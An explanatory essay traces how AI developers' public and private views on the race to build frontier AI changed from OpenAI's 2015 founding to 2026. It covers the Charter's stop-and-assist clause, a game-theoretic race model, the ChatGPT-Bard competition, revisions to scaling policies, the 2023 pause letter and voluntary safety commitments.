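# How Views on the Race to Build Frontier AI Shifted from 2015 to 2025

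## OpenAI's founding and the 2018 Charter

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and, by extension, the few companies that build them. Several of these companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's Charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When more than one developer wants to build AGI first, each has a reason to move faster or take fewer precautions than it would alone, because it expects its rivals to do the same. This pressure is usually called race dynamics.

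Between 2015 and 2025, the people who build and govern frontier AI changed their views on the race to develop it, or at least what they said about it in public. Early promises to avoid a race were followed by open competition between companies, then a brief attempt at cooperation, and by 2025 talk of a contest between the United States and China. OpenAI's founders wrote down both why they were entering the race and when they would leave it.

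In 2015 the recognised leader was DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had bought the year before. Google had a second AI laboratory, Google Brain, and Facebook had one too. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of the founders' correspondence, shows that OpenAI had far less computing hardware than these larger companies. In July 2017, a year and a half after OpenAI's launch, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 of the graphics chips used to train AI systems and Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000, compared with OpenAI's 600.

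### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published two years before OpenAI was founded, expressed the worry about racing as a simple mathematical model. Each of n teams receives a random capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner switches on its AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everybody.

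A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases its risk of disaster is now ε higher. The gain and loss balance when se/µ = 1/n. Each team therefore picks a safety level of s = µ/(en), and the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en),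 or zero once µ reaches en.

When µ = 1 and e = 1 in the model, the risk of disaster is zero with one team, 50% with two and 80% with five. No team is reckless, and all of them rank a disaster as the worst outcome, so the risk rises only because there are more teams. Enmity, e, matters as much. With two teams, halving it to 0.5 reduces the risk to zero.

More surprisingly, knowledge makes things worse. If each team learns its own capability, the weak ones gamble to make up the gap. If all capabilities are public, the leader can afford only as much safety as its lead over the runner-up permits, namely the lead divided by e. Any more, and the runner-up would do better to cut corners and overtake. The model's formulas give these risks of disaster at µ = 1:

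| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The result about knowledge depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption. In its model, two states race, and a lead only improves a state's odds of winning, by an amount that depends on a parameter m (decisiveness). With a lead of 0.1, the front-runner wins about 52% of the time at m = 1 and about 99% of the time at m = 50.

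Revealing capabilities leads rivals to relax if they are far apart and to cut safety sharply if they are nearly even. Emery-Xu and his co-authors found that public knowledge of capabilities is less dangerous than private knowledge, except when decisiveness, or how much a small lead is worth, is high. Nobody has measured decisiveness for AGI, so it is unclear whether openness would reduce the danger.

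### What the founders wrote to each other

Most of what outsiders know about the founders' private reasoning comes from the lawsuit that Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, later brought against the company. Some of the emails are court documents, and OpenAI published others on its blog in 2024. The record is selective because the two sides were arguing over whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit origins, and each picked what helped its case. In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI accused Musk of cherry-picking from the private journal of Greg Brockman, another co-founder. The trial did not settle what the documents prove. The jury decided in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

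The idea of OpenAI first appears in an email that Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, sent to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would belong to the world through a nonprofit, and he promised to support regulation. A month later he described the mission as building the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement".

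Altman's argument assumes that AGI is coming whatever anyone does, and that it matters a great deal who gets there first. If both are true, starting another laboratory looks like a duty. Altman defended the first assumption in one sentence of the email, and did not ask whether a new competitor would make AGI arrive sooner or make Google less careful.

The founders used gentler language in public. Brockman wrote in November 2015 that he wanted OpenAI to enter the field as "a neutral group" and to shift the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". But competition for staff began on the day of the launch, 11 December, when Altman reported hearing that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone OpenAI had hired. The next day OpenAI raised each founding employee's salary by $100,000 and asked them to promise personally to ignore all counteroffers.

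In February 2016 Musk put the chance of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" within two or three years at probably more than 10%, and added that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. Three days later he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". Overestimating rivals is hazardous in a race with a trade-off between safety and capability, though it may be sound in business. Emery-Xu and colleagues note from earlier work that a racer who overrates its rival may invest too much in capability and so raise the risk for everyone.

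There is little evidence from DeepMind's side. The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024) quotes Nando de Freitas, a former senior researcher there who reported to its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, as calling most of the emails' allegations about DeepMind "absolute rubbish". He said that DeepMind had opened its laboratories to these people, especially Musk, and that "they abused our openness". De Freitas was speaking eight years after the event and by then worked for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, so he had no obvious motive to flatter DeepMind.

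OpenAI's founders were telling interviewers at the time that they would give their research away, as a safeguard against any one company owning AI. Hassabis also objected to this plan, warning Musk in an email on 2 January 2016 that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might be "actually very dangerous". Early releases of the email hid the sender's name, but the trial exhibit in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) shows that it was Hassabis.

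Sutskever answered within the hour, though only to his colleagues. He restated the worry that if AI improves very suddenly, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then publishing everything helps unscrupulous developers with the most hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AGI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science", although sharing was the right strategy for the time being, at least for recruitment. Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

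So the founders had privately conceded much of Hassabis's point within a month of the launch. Some of this reached the press in March 2016, when Brockman drafted an answer for *Wired* acknowledging that OpenAI might one day hold back a dangerous technology, but the remark about recruitment stayed private.

The founders also discussed a race between countries. In July 2017 Musk forwarded a *New York Times* article about China's plan to lead in AI by 2030, with the comment "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop." Brockman agreed completely and sketched a path in three stages: a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company for research and hardware from 2018, and then a "Government project (when: ??)". The exchange is a few lines long, and the archive shows no plan that followed from it. Still, the founders were discussing a national race, with OpenAI's work ending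 up under state control, eight years before such talk became common.

Musk wanted initial control of the planned for-profit company, but Sutskever and Brockman objected. On 20 September 2017 they wrote to him that OpenAI existed "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared his concern that Hassabis might create one, so they thought it would be a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself. Musk called this the final straw and said he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to stay with the nonprofit.

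In January 2018, Elon Musk declared OpenAI to be "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Greg Brockman's reply rejected racing more clearly than anything else in the correspondence. He wrote that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI's biggest tool was "the moral high ground". To keep it, he argued, OpenAI had to show that it was not willing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race".

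Two things weaken this email as evidence. *OpenAI Email Archives* marks it as one of the emails that OpenAI itself chose to publish. It also contains a plan for custom chips, a "massive AI data center" and growth from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 at the end of 2020, so Brockman was asking for the means to compete in every stage of the race except the last.

Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, raised a different doubt that night. He told Musk that a laboratory that could not seriously compete with Google but kept publishing might be "making things worse", because Google could copy any advance and apply it at far greater scale. Musk left OpenAI's board the following month.

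### The stop-and-assist clause

OpenAI released its Charter, a short public statement of principles, in April 2018. Altman had sent Musk the draft a week earlier, and Musk replied, "Sounds fine". Within the month, Jack Clark, OpenAI's strategy and communications director, attached the full text to his testimony to Congress, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2018). He called for making it easier and more acceptable for private companies to commit publicly to such standards, and hoped these norms could later serve as templates for law.

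Few companies have ever offered a competitor as much as OpenAI did in the Charter's most unusual passage. OpenAI wrote that it feared late-stage AGI development could become a race without time for adequate precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would therefore "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI did not ask the other project for anything in return, including similar restraint.

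It is unclear how much the Charter's commitment to stop competing with and start assisting a rival close to AGI bound OpenAI. OpenAI wrote only that a typical trigger "might be" "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Someone would have to estimate that chance, even though the rival's best work may be secret and the Charter's definition of AGI comes with no test. The definition also changed in the final week before publication. The draft that Altman sent to Musk referred to most economically valuable creative work, and the published version dropped "creative".

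OpenAI also did not specify who would decide whether a rival is "value-aligned", so in practice OpenAI would decide. In 2018 DeepMind was the project most likely to come close to AGI first, and OpenAI's leaders had written a few months earlier that DeepMind's chief executive might create a dictatorship. They seem unlikely to have judged his project value-aligned.

The Charter left the other details of its promise to assist a rival to "case-by-case agreements". These would have to cover what assisting means (lending staff, handing over computing power, sharing unpublished methods), what happens to OpenAI's own models, and what happens if the rival declines the help. In a draft announcement of OpenAI's new "capped-profit" company in March 2019, Altman wrote that OpenAI was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if investors got reduced payouts or none, and that investors and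 employees signed agreements putting the Charter first. Those agreements gave the promise some contractual basis, but they did not settle what would trigger it or who would decide whether it had been triggered.

The Charter also gives OpenAI a reason to compete. It says that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affects society, because advocacy for good policy and safety would not be enough. The two passages are consistent in principle, since OpenAI would compete hard until the late stage and then give way if somebody suitable was ahead. But a company that has spent years at the cutting edge has investors, staff and habits that depend on staying there, and those same people would have to decide that it was time to stop.

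### The founders' reasoning against the model

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, founding OpenAI increases the danger simply by raising n, the number of teams. The size of the increase depends on how many teams are already racing. With µ and e both at 1 and no team knowing its own or any other team's capability, a second team adds 50 percentage points of risk, a third adds about 17 and a fifth adds 5. OpenAI's entry therefore did the most harm if DeepMind was really alone in front in 2015, as Musk seems to have believed, and limited harm if Google, Facebook and a few others were already serious contenders.

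The same arithmetic supports the stop-and-assist clause. Merging the last two contenders cuts the risk from 50% to zero, a larger reduction than any other merger achieves, and the clause is meant for that late stage. Armstrong and his co-authors recommended encouraging teams to merge.

The condition about values spoils some of this. A value-aligned rival is one whose success OpenAI would not much mind, so e is already low, and low enmity is where the model needs a merger least. The dangerous case is a rival whose victory looks like a catastrophe, and there the clause does not apply. (Low enmity is no complete protection, though. Two teams at e = 0.5 still face a 56% risk if each knows its own capability.)

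The founders' good intentions do not solve this problem either. Altman wanted safety to be a first-class requirement, but every team in the model also wants to avoid disaster, and they still cut corners because of what they expect the other teams to do.

A better reply for the founders is that the model leaves out what they feared most. It counts only one kind of catastrophe, an AI that goes wrong, so a lone developer who takes every precaution and succeeds poses zero risk in the model. But that developer would have sole control of a working AGI, which is the "AGI dictatorship" of the 2017 email. The model includes how much the losing teams would hate this outcome, as enmity, but not what it would mean for everybody else.

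Brockman wrote in his draft answers for *Wired* that many agents of roughly equal ability could keep any one bad actor in check. If that is right, having more such agents gives more protection against tyranny but raises the chance of an accident. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how likely each danger was, and nobody tries to compare the two in the released emails.

### What became of the clause

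On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which lists five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It does not include the Charter's stop-and-assist clause. Instead, OpenAI expects "periods where we need to collaborate", in which it would work with governments, international bodies and rival AGI developers to adequately solve serious safety problems before going further. This could mean a joint pause, which the Charter never mentioned. But the statement does not specify what would trigger such a period, and collaborating would not involve OpenAI giving up the lead.

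Altman also promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he did not explain in the post why the clause is missing.

OpenAI had not formally withdrawn its promise to step aside for a safer project, though Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, understandably concluded that it would no longer do so. The Charter page was still online on 24 June 2026, with the clause in the same words that Clark had given Congress eight years before. But in the public policy agenda it issued on 3 June, OpenAI (2026) named the five new principles as the ones that guide its work. Most likely, the clause had lapsed in practice and nobody had taken it down.

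The situation it was written for may have arrived soon afterwards. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes a week in September when OpenAI's own leaders spoke of AGI's arrival and a researcher resigned from rival Anthropic over what he saw as a race between the two companies. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward "at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes. However, the remedy under discussion was for governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field. Axios did not report either company offering to stop and help the other.

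On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that commercial competition "helps prevent a concentration of power", which is close to what the founders had told each other in 2015. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they now also proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

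## ChatGPT's release and the open race between companies

The Charter allowed OpenAI to compete hard until AGI was close. On 30 November 2022 the company released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use online for free. Within ten weeks, Google and Microsoft were competing openly for customers.

Google already had a similar system, LaMDA, but had kept it from the general public. In early November Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, told the Associated Press that the company did not want people producing text in bulk "without any controls" and that it would be irresponsible for Google to lead the way in this.

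After ChatGPT came out, Google reportedly declared a "code red" because a chatbot that answers questions threatened its search engine. By the end of January, managers had told one of its AI teams to prioritize a response to ChatGPT, according to a leaked memo described in O'Brien's *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* (2023). On 6 February, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA. Google gave it first to a group of "trusted testers" and promised a public release within weeks, according to Bove's *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* (2023).

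Microsoft had announced a $10 billion investment in OpenAI in January, on top of about $3 billion since 2019. The day after Google announced Bard, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Sam Altman presented a new version of the Bing search engine that used AI. Bing had just over 3% of the search market and Google about 93%, so Microsoft had much to gain from challenging it. Nadella said he hoped Google would "come out and show that they can dance", and added, "I want people to know that we made them dance." He told CBS that it was "a new race".

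Bard then made a factual error in a promotional video, and Google's parent company lost over $100 billion in market value. *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete* (Bove, 2023) quotes an analyst who thought investors were now worried about Google's AI efforts in general. If he was right, investors were reacting to Google being behind at least as much as to its carelessness.

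### Did ChatGPT start the race?

Microsoft's executives had been worrying about the race for more than three years before the public noticed it. In 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, sent Nadella and Bill Gates an email with the subject line "thoughts on OpenAI". He admitted that he had been wrong to be "highly dismissive" of rival laboratories' early game-playing projects. When he looked into the gap between Google and Microsoft in training models, he got "very, very worried". Microsoft had needed about six months to train one of its models because its infrastructure was not good enough, and he judged the company "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning.

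In 2019, Microsoft's chief technology officer sent an email to its CEO, Satya Nadella, who copied in the chief financial officer and replied that this was "why I want us to do this". Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI the same year. Unlike Nadella's interviews, the email was private, but a heavily redacted version became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google, as Confino recounts in *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (2024).

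The companies were already competing for hardware, staff and capability, but they had not yet rushed to release their chatbots to the public. In 2025 Pichai said that in a different world Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". He said Google had held back because the product "still had a lot of issues" and had not reached a level where "people would've been okay with Google putting out that product".

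Taken at face value, Pichai's account means that ChatGPT brought Google's release forward by months, not years. But he had an obvious interest in making the gap sound small. His explanation is also mostly about Google's reputation, and what the public will tolerate from one company depends on what others have already released. Nor had Google fixed the issues by launch. It later had to apologise for inaccurate images from its Gemini model, and its AI search summaries included advice to eat glue and rocks. ChatGPT probably lowered the standard a chatbot had to meet before Google would release it.

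### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI had considered this kind of effect before it released its next model, GPT-4, in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a safety document, called a system card, with a short section on "acceleration". The section describes OpenAI's concern about "racing dynamics leading to a decline in safety standards", the spread of bad norms, and AI advancing sooner than it otherwise would. A footnote quotes the Charter's stop-and-assist clause.

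OpenAI said it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and refinement before launching GPT-4, partly out of concern about feeding a race. Outside experts had begun testing the model in August 2022, so ChatGPT came out in the middle of this work. ChatGPT was based on a weaker model, and its release set off the scramble at Google while OpenAI was still holding GPT-4 back.

OpenAI also recruited forecasters, chosen for their track records in forecasting competitions, to predict how changes to the timing of GPT-4's launch, its publicity and the way OpenAI sold access would affect concrete indicators of acceleration. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, and so would a quieter publicity campaign than the one for GPT-3, an earlier model. A company mainly concerned with limiting acceleration would have taken both steps, though the forecasters were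 predicting effects and not giving advice.

OpenAI did not wait the extra six months, and did not explain why in that section. On publicity, it said recent launches had shown the limits of keeping quiet about a product that offers "novel accessible capabilities". ChatGPT is the obvious example, since OpenAI had introduced it only as a research preview.

OpenAI published neither the indicators nor the size of the predicted effects, so outsiders cannot tell how valuable the delay it turned down would have been. The company called its forecasting of acceleration experimental. A separate analysis in the same section concluded that GPT-4's international impact would most likely come through higher demand for competing products in other countries.

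### The case for taking part

OpenAI argued that it should release models anyway because it learns from each release how to make the next one safer. The system card has some evidence for this. OpenAI trained GPT-4 partly on ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as untrue, and GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model on an internal test of avoiding made-up statements. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to comply with requests for disallowed content.

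Learning from public releases works for faults that are common, visible to users and easy to correct afterwards, but it is a poor guide to a disaster that happens once. Competitors also learn from each release what is possible and what customers will pay for.

Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI staff, had a different argument. Its *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) argued that safety researchers need frontier models to work on. It argued that some of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level, and that some safety methods, such as having AI models debate each other, work only with large models. Researchers also need to see how well their methods work as models grow, and if large models are very dangerous, proving it will probably require experiments on large models. Renting access to another company's model would not be enough, because much of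 the research involves changing a model or examining its inner workings.

Anthropic said that this created "a difficult trade-off". Safety research at the frontier could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, while too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying obsolete systems. It would have preferred the transition to take "centuries rather than years or decades", but felt it had to prepare for the speed it expected. Altman had reasoned similarly when he proposed OpenAI in 2015.

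Anthropic offered its handling of the chatbot Claude as proof of restraint. It wrote that it had trained the first version in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and that it began to deploy Claude once "the gap between it and the public state of the art" had narrowed. This fits the order of events, since the public got Claude only after ChatGPT. In October 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, in a paper for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treated the delay as a costly signal, meaning an action that is credible because the sender gives something up, in this case possible revenue. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time and had no commercial reason to praise a rival. Still, both the training date and the motive for the delay come from Anthropic's own account.

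Anthropic's restraint was also designed to last only until someone else released something comparable. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Anthropic core views on AI safety*, one reader asked why Anthropic had deployed Claude when doing so seemed only to increase "arms race dynamics". Another recalled that a limited release had come about two months after the bankruptcy of FTX, Anthropic's biggest funder, and a month before a $300 million investment from Google. If that timing is right, money may have influenced the release as much as the state of the art did.

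The reader's objection applies to any careful newcomer. As a rough illustration, in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a newcomer that stays careful barely reduces the risk of disaster, and one that becomes competitive increases it. With two teams, µ and e both at 1, and no knowledge of anyone's capability, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the risk is 50%. If a third team joins and always takes every precaution, while the other two carry on as before, it wins only one race in 24 and the risk falls to 48%. If the newcomer instead competes on the same terms as the others, all three lower their safety level to a third and the risk rises to 67%.

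Anthropic's reply depends on the idea that one company can change how the others behave, which the model leaves out. It calls this a "race to the top", meaning competition that gives companies reason to improve their safeguards instead of weakening them (Anthropic, 2026). Its main tool for this was the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities.

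OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, came up with the idea of such policies, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers that have published one. Anthropic also points to laws in California and New York that require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. This influence is real and greater than one would expect from the model, but it mostly concerns written policies, which companies can rewrite when competition gets harder.

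### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, updated on 15 April 2025, sets out the safeguards the company requires before releasing a model with dangerous capabilities, such as one that could help a novice make a known biological weapon. The update added that if another developer releases such a system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require".

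OpenAI reasoned that the rival's release would already have raised the risk to the world, and that its own precautions could then do less to reduce it. To make the change, OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that the situation had arisen, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it publicly. "In order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety", it would also keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

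In its Charter, OpenAI promised to help a careful rival but didn't say what it would do about a careless one. The 2025 clause covers that case by allowing OpenAI to be less careful itself. The conditions are better than nothing, and the duty to announce any change matters most, because outsiders can check it. The others are weaker than they look. The more harm a rival has already made possible, the easier it is to argue that OpenAI adds little to it. And a company that only has to be more careful than its least careful competitor can still weaken its safeguards a great deal.

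Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and sought comment from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risks. OpenAI has kept the policy, and in May 2026 called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

Competition was still strong on 1 December 2025, when Altman declared a "code red" of his own, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3. *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) describes a memo in which he moved resources to improving ChatGPT, postponed other projects, including advertising, and promised a new model for the following week. OpenAI had 800 million weekly users, but it was also counting on raising another $100 billion.

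Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

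The policy describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Its announcement gave further reasons: tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had moved slowly, and no company could meet some of the highest security requirements alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

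Anthropic did not give up on delay altogether. An appendix promises it in two situations, both involving models that could at least double the pace of AI progress:

- **Anthropic has a clear lead.** It will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **All relevant competitors have strong protections.** It will delay until its own are at least as good.

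The first promise closely resembles how the front-runner behaves in Armstrong and colleagues' model when all capabilities are public, taking only as much care over safety as its lead allows. Neither promise covers a close contest with a careless rival, which is the situation people usually fear. In that case, Anthropic must explain its reasoning in a published risk report. If the report relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose the same risks anyway, the board and an independent trust must approve it.

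Under these conditional commitments, a developer promises restraint only if others show restraint too. If every developer adopted them, they could all be careful and meet the terms, but they could also all press on, each citing the others' lack of restraint. One developer would still have to show restraint first, or a government would have to make them all do so together.

Tegmark blamed the companies for the lack of such a government. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, he argued that they had stalled regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their promises into law. This criticism is fair to the industry but less fair to Anthropic's new policy, which calls for outside bodies to judge all frontier developers. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the employee who led the revision defended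 it as the right way to reduce risk and wrote that some of the old requirements had been distorting Anthropic's safety work. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing even if its rivals did not.

Companies did hold back on their own later in 2026. In April Anthropic released its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected partners because the model was skilled at cyberattacks, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. In August OpenAI paused over safety concerns. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called this a positive sign in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She also discussed "pacing the frontier", a new term for slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. She described it as laboratories giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable standards. Axios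 saw no assurance that OpenAI or Anthropic would take that time, and expected market pressure to help decide how long any such effort lasted.

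## The 2023 hopes for cooperation, from the pause letter to the Seoul summit

The rush to build frontier AI in early 2023 gave people a concrete reason to ask for restraint, especially since some developers thought the technology might one day be catastrophic.

OpenAI also raised the idea in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay it published on 24 February, less than three weeks after Nadella said he wanted to make Google dance. The company cited its Charter clause about assisting other organisations "instead of racing with them", and said AGI developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down "at critical junctures". It wanted independent audits before new systems were released, and wanted governments to have insight into very large training runs. It added that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used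 for new models.

That last proposal, a cap on the growth of computing power, would slow every developer that accepted it, and computing power is easier to count than ideas or talent. But OpenAI gave no date for the cap and, as in its Charter, left restraint for a later stage. In the meantime it planned to keep releasing models, arguing that society adapts better to gradual change than to a sudden jump.

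### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March, eight days after the release of GPT-4. The institute quoted OpenAI's sentence about limiting computing power at some later point and replied, "We agree. That point is now."

The pause letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange one quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research and the use of products already on the market could continue.

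The letter has 31,810 signatures. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in AI, signed it, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. So did Elon Musk, who had registered a new AI company, xAI, two weeks before the letter's date.

No leading developer announced a pause. Altman said in April that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", but added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Pichai doubted that a pause could work without governments. In May, seven weeks after the letter's date, he announced that Google was training Gemini, its next model.

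The terms of the proposal help explain this. OpenAI would have had to stop, while everyone behind it could have kept training up to the level of GPT-4. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a front-runner with a smaller lead has less room for caution when racing resumes. The institute's remedy was the shared protocols, which would have protected everyone whoever was ahead. But six months was very little time to write them, agree on them and find someone to enforce them.

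### Four agreements

Governments and companies instead agreed on how developers should behave while they built more powerful systems.

**White House commitments, July 2023.** Seven American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight promises, listed in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or the ability to copy themselves, share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft, and publish safety reports. Where the promises concerned particular models, they covered only models more powerful than any then available, so GPT-4 was exempt. The companies intended to keep the promises until laws covered the same issues. Some promises involved outside oversight, but O'Brien and Miller (2023) reported in *White House sets AI safeguard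 agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

**Frontier Model Forum, July 2023.** Five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to support safety research, identify good practice and share information with governments. The joint announcement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), required members to show a "strong commitment to frontier model safety" but named no outside body to judge whether they had. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

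**Bletchley Declaration, November 2023.** At a summit in England, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The United States and China signed. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories said they intended to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies, which could differ from country to country. The declaration contains no enforceable duties, so observers could check little beyond whether the countries met again in 2024.

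Sixteen companies, including Zhipu of China, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, defining thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable. "In the extreme", the companies would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, according to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They also promised to be open about how they carried this out, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

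Only the Seoul commitments contain anything like a promise to slow or stop development, and each company set its own threshold and judged whether a model had crossed it. Below the threshold, a company could go as fast as it liked. None of the four texts includes OpenAI's suggested limit on the growth of computing power. OpenAI also wanted governments to have insight into large training runs. On 30 October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report their largest runs to the government, but President Trump revoked the requirement in January 2025.

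### Arguments over the promises

Supporters knew the promises were limited. Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, called the White House commitments a "small but positive first step", as quoted in VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards*. The White House itself called them "only a first step" and said new laws would be needed. James Steyer of the nonprofit Common Sense Media doubted that further steps would follow, telling the Associated Press that many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk" after such pledges.

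Other critics worried about future laws. *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* (Confino, 2023) described the Frontier Model Forum as possibly "the first true A.I. lobby". Smaller competitors feared that established companies would help write rules that only those companies could afford to follow. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had given them some reason to fear this by supporting a licensing regime for highly capable models.

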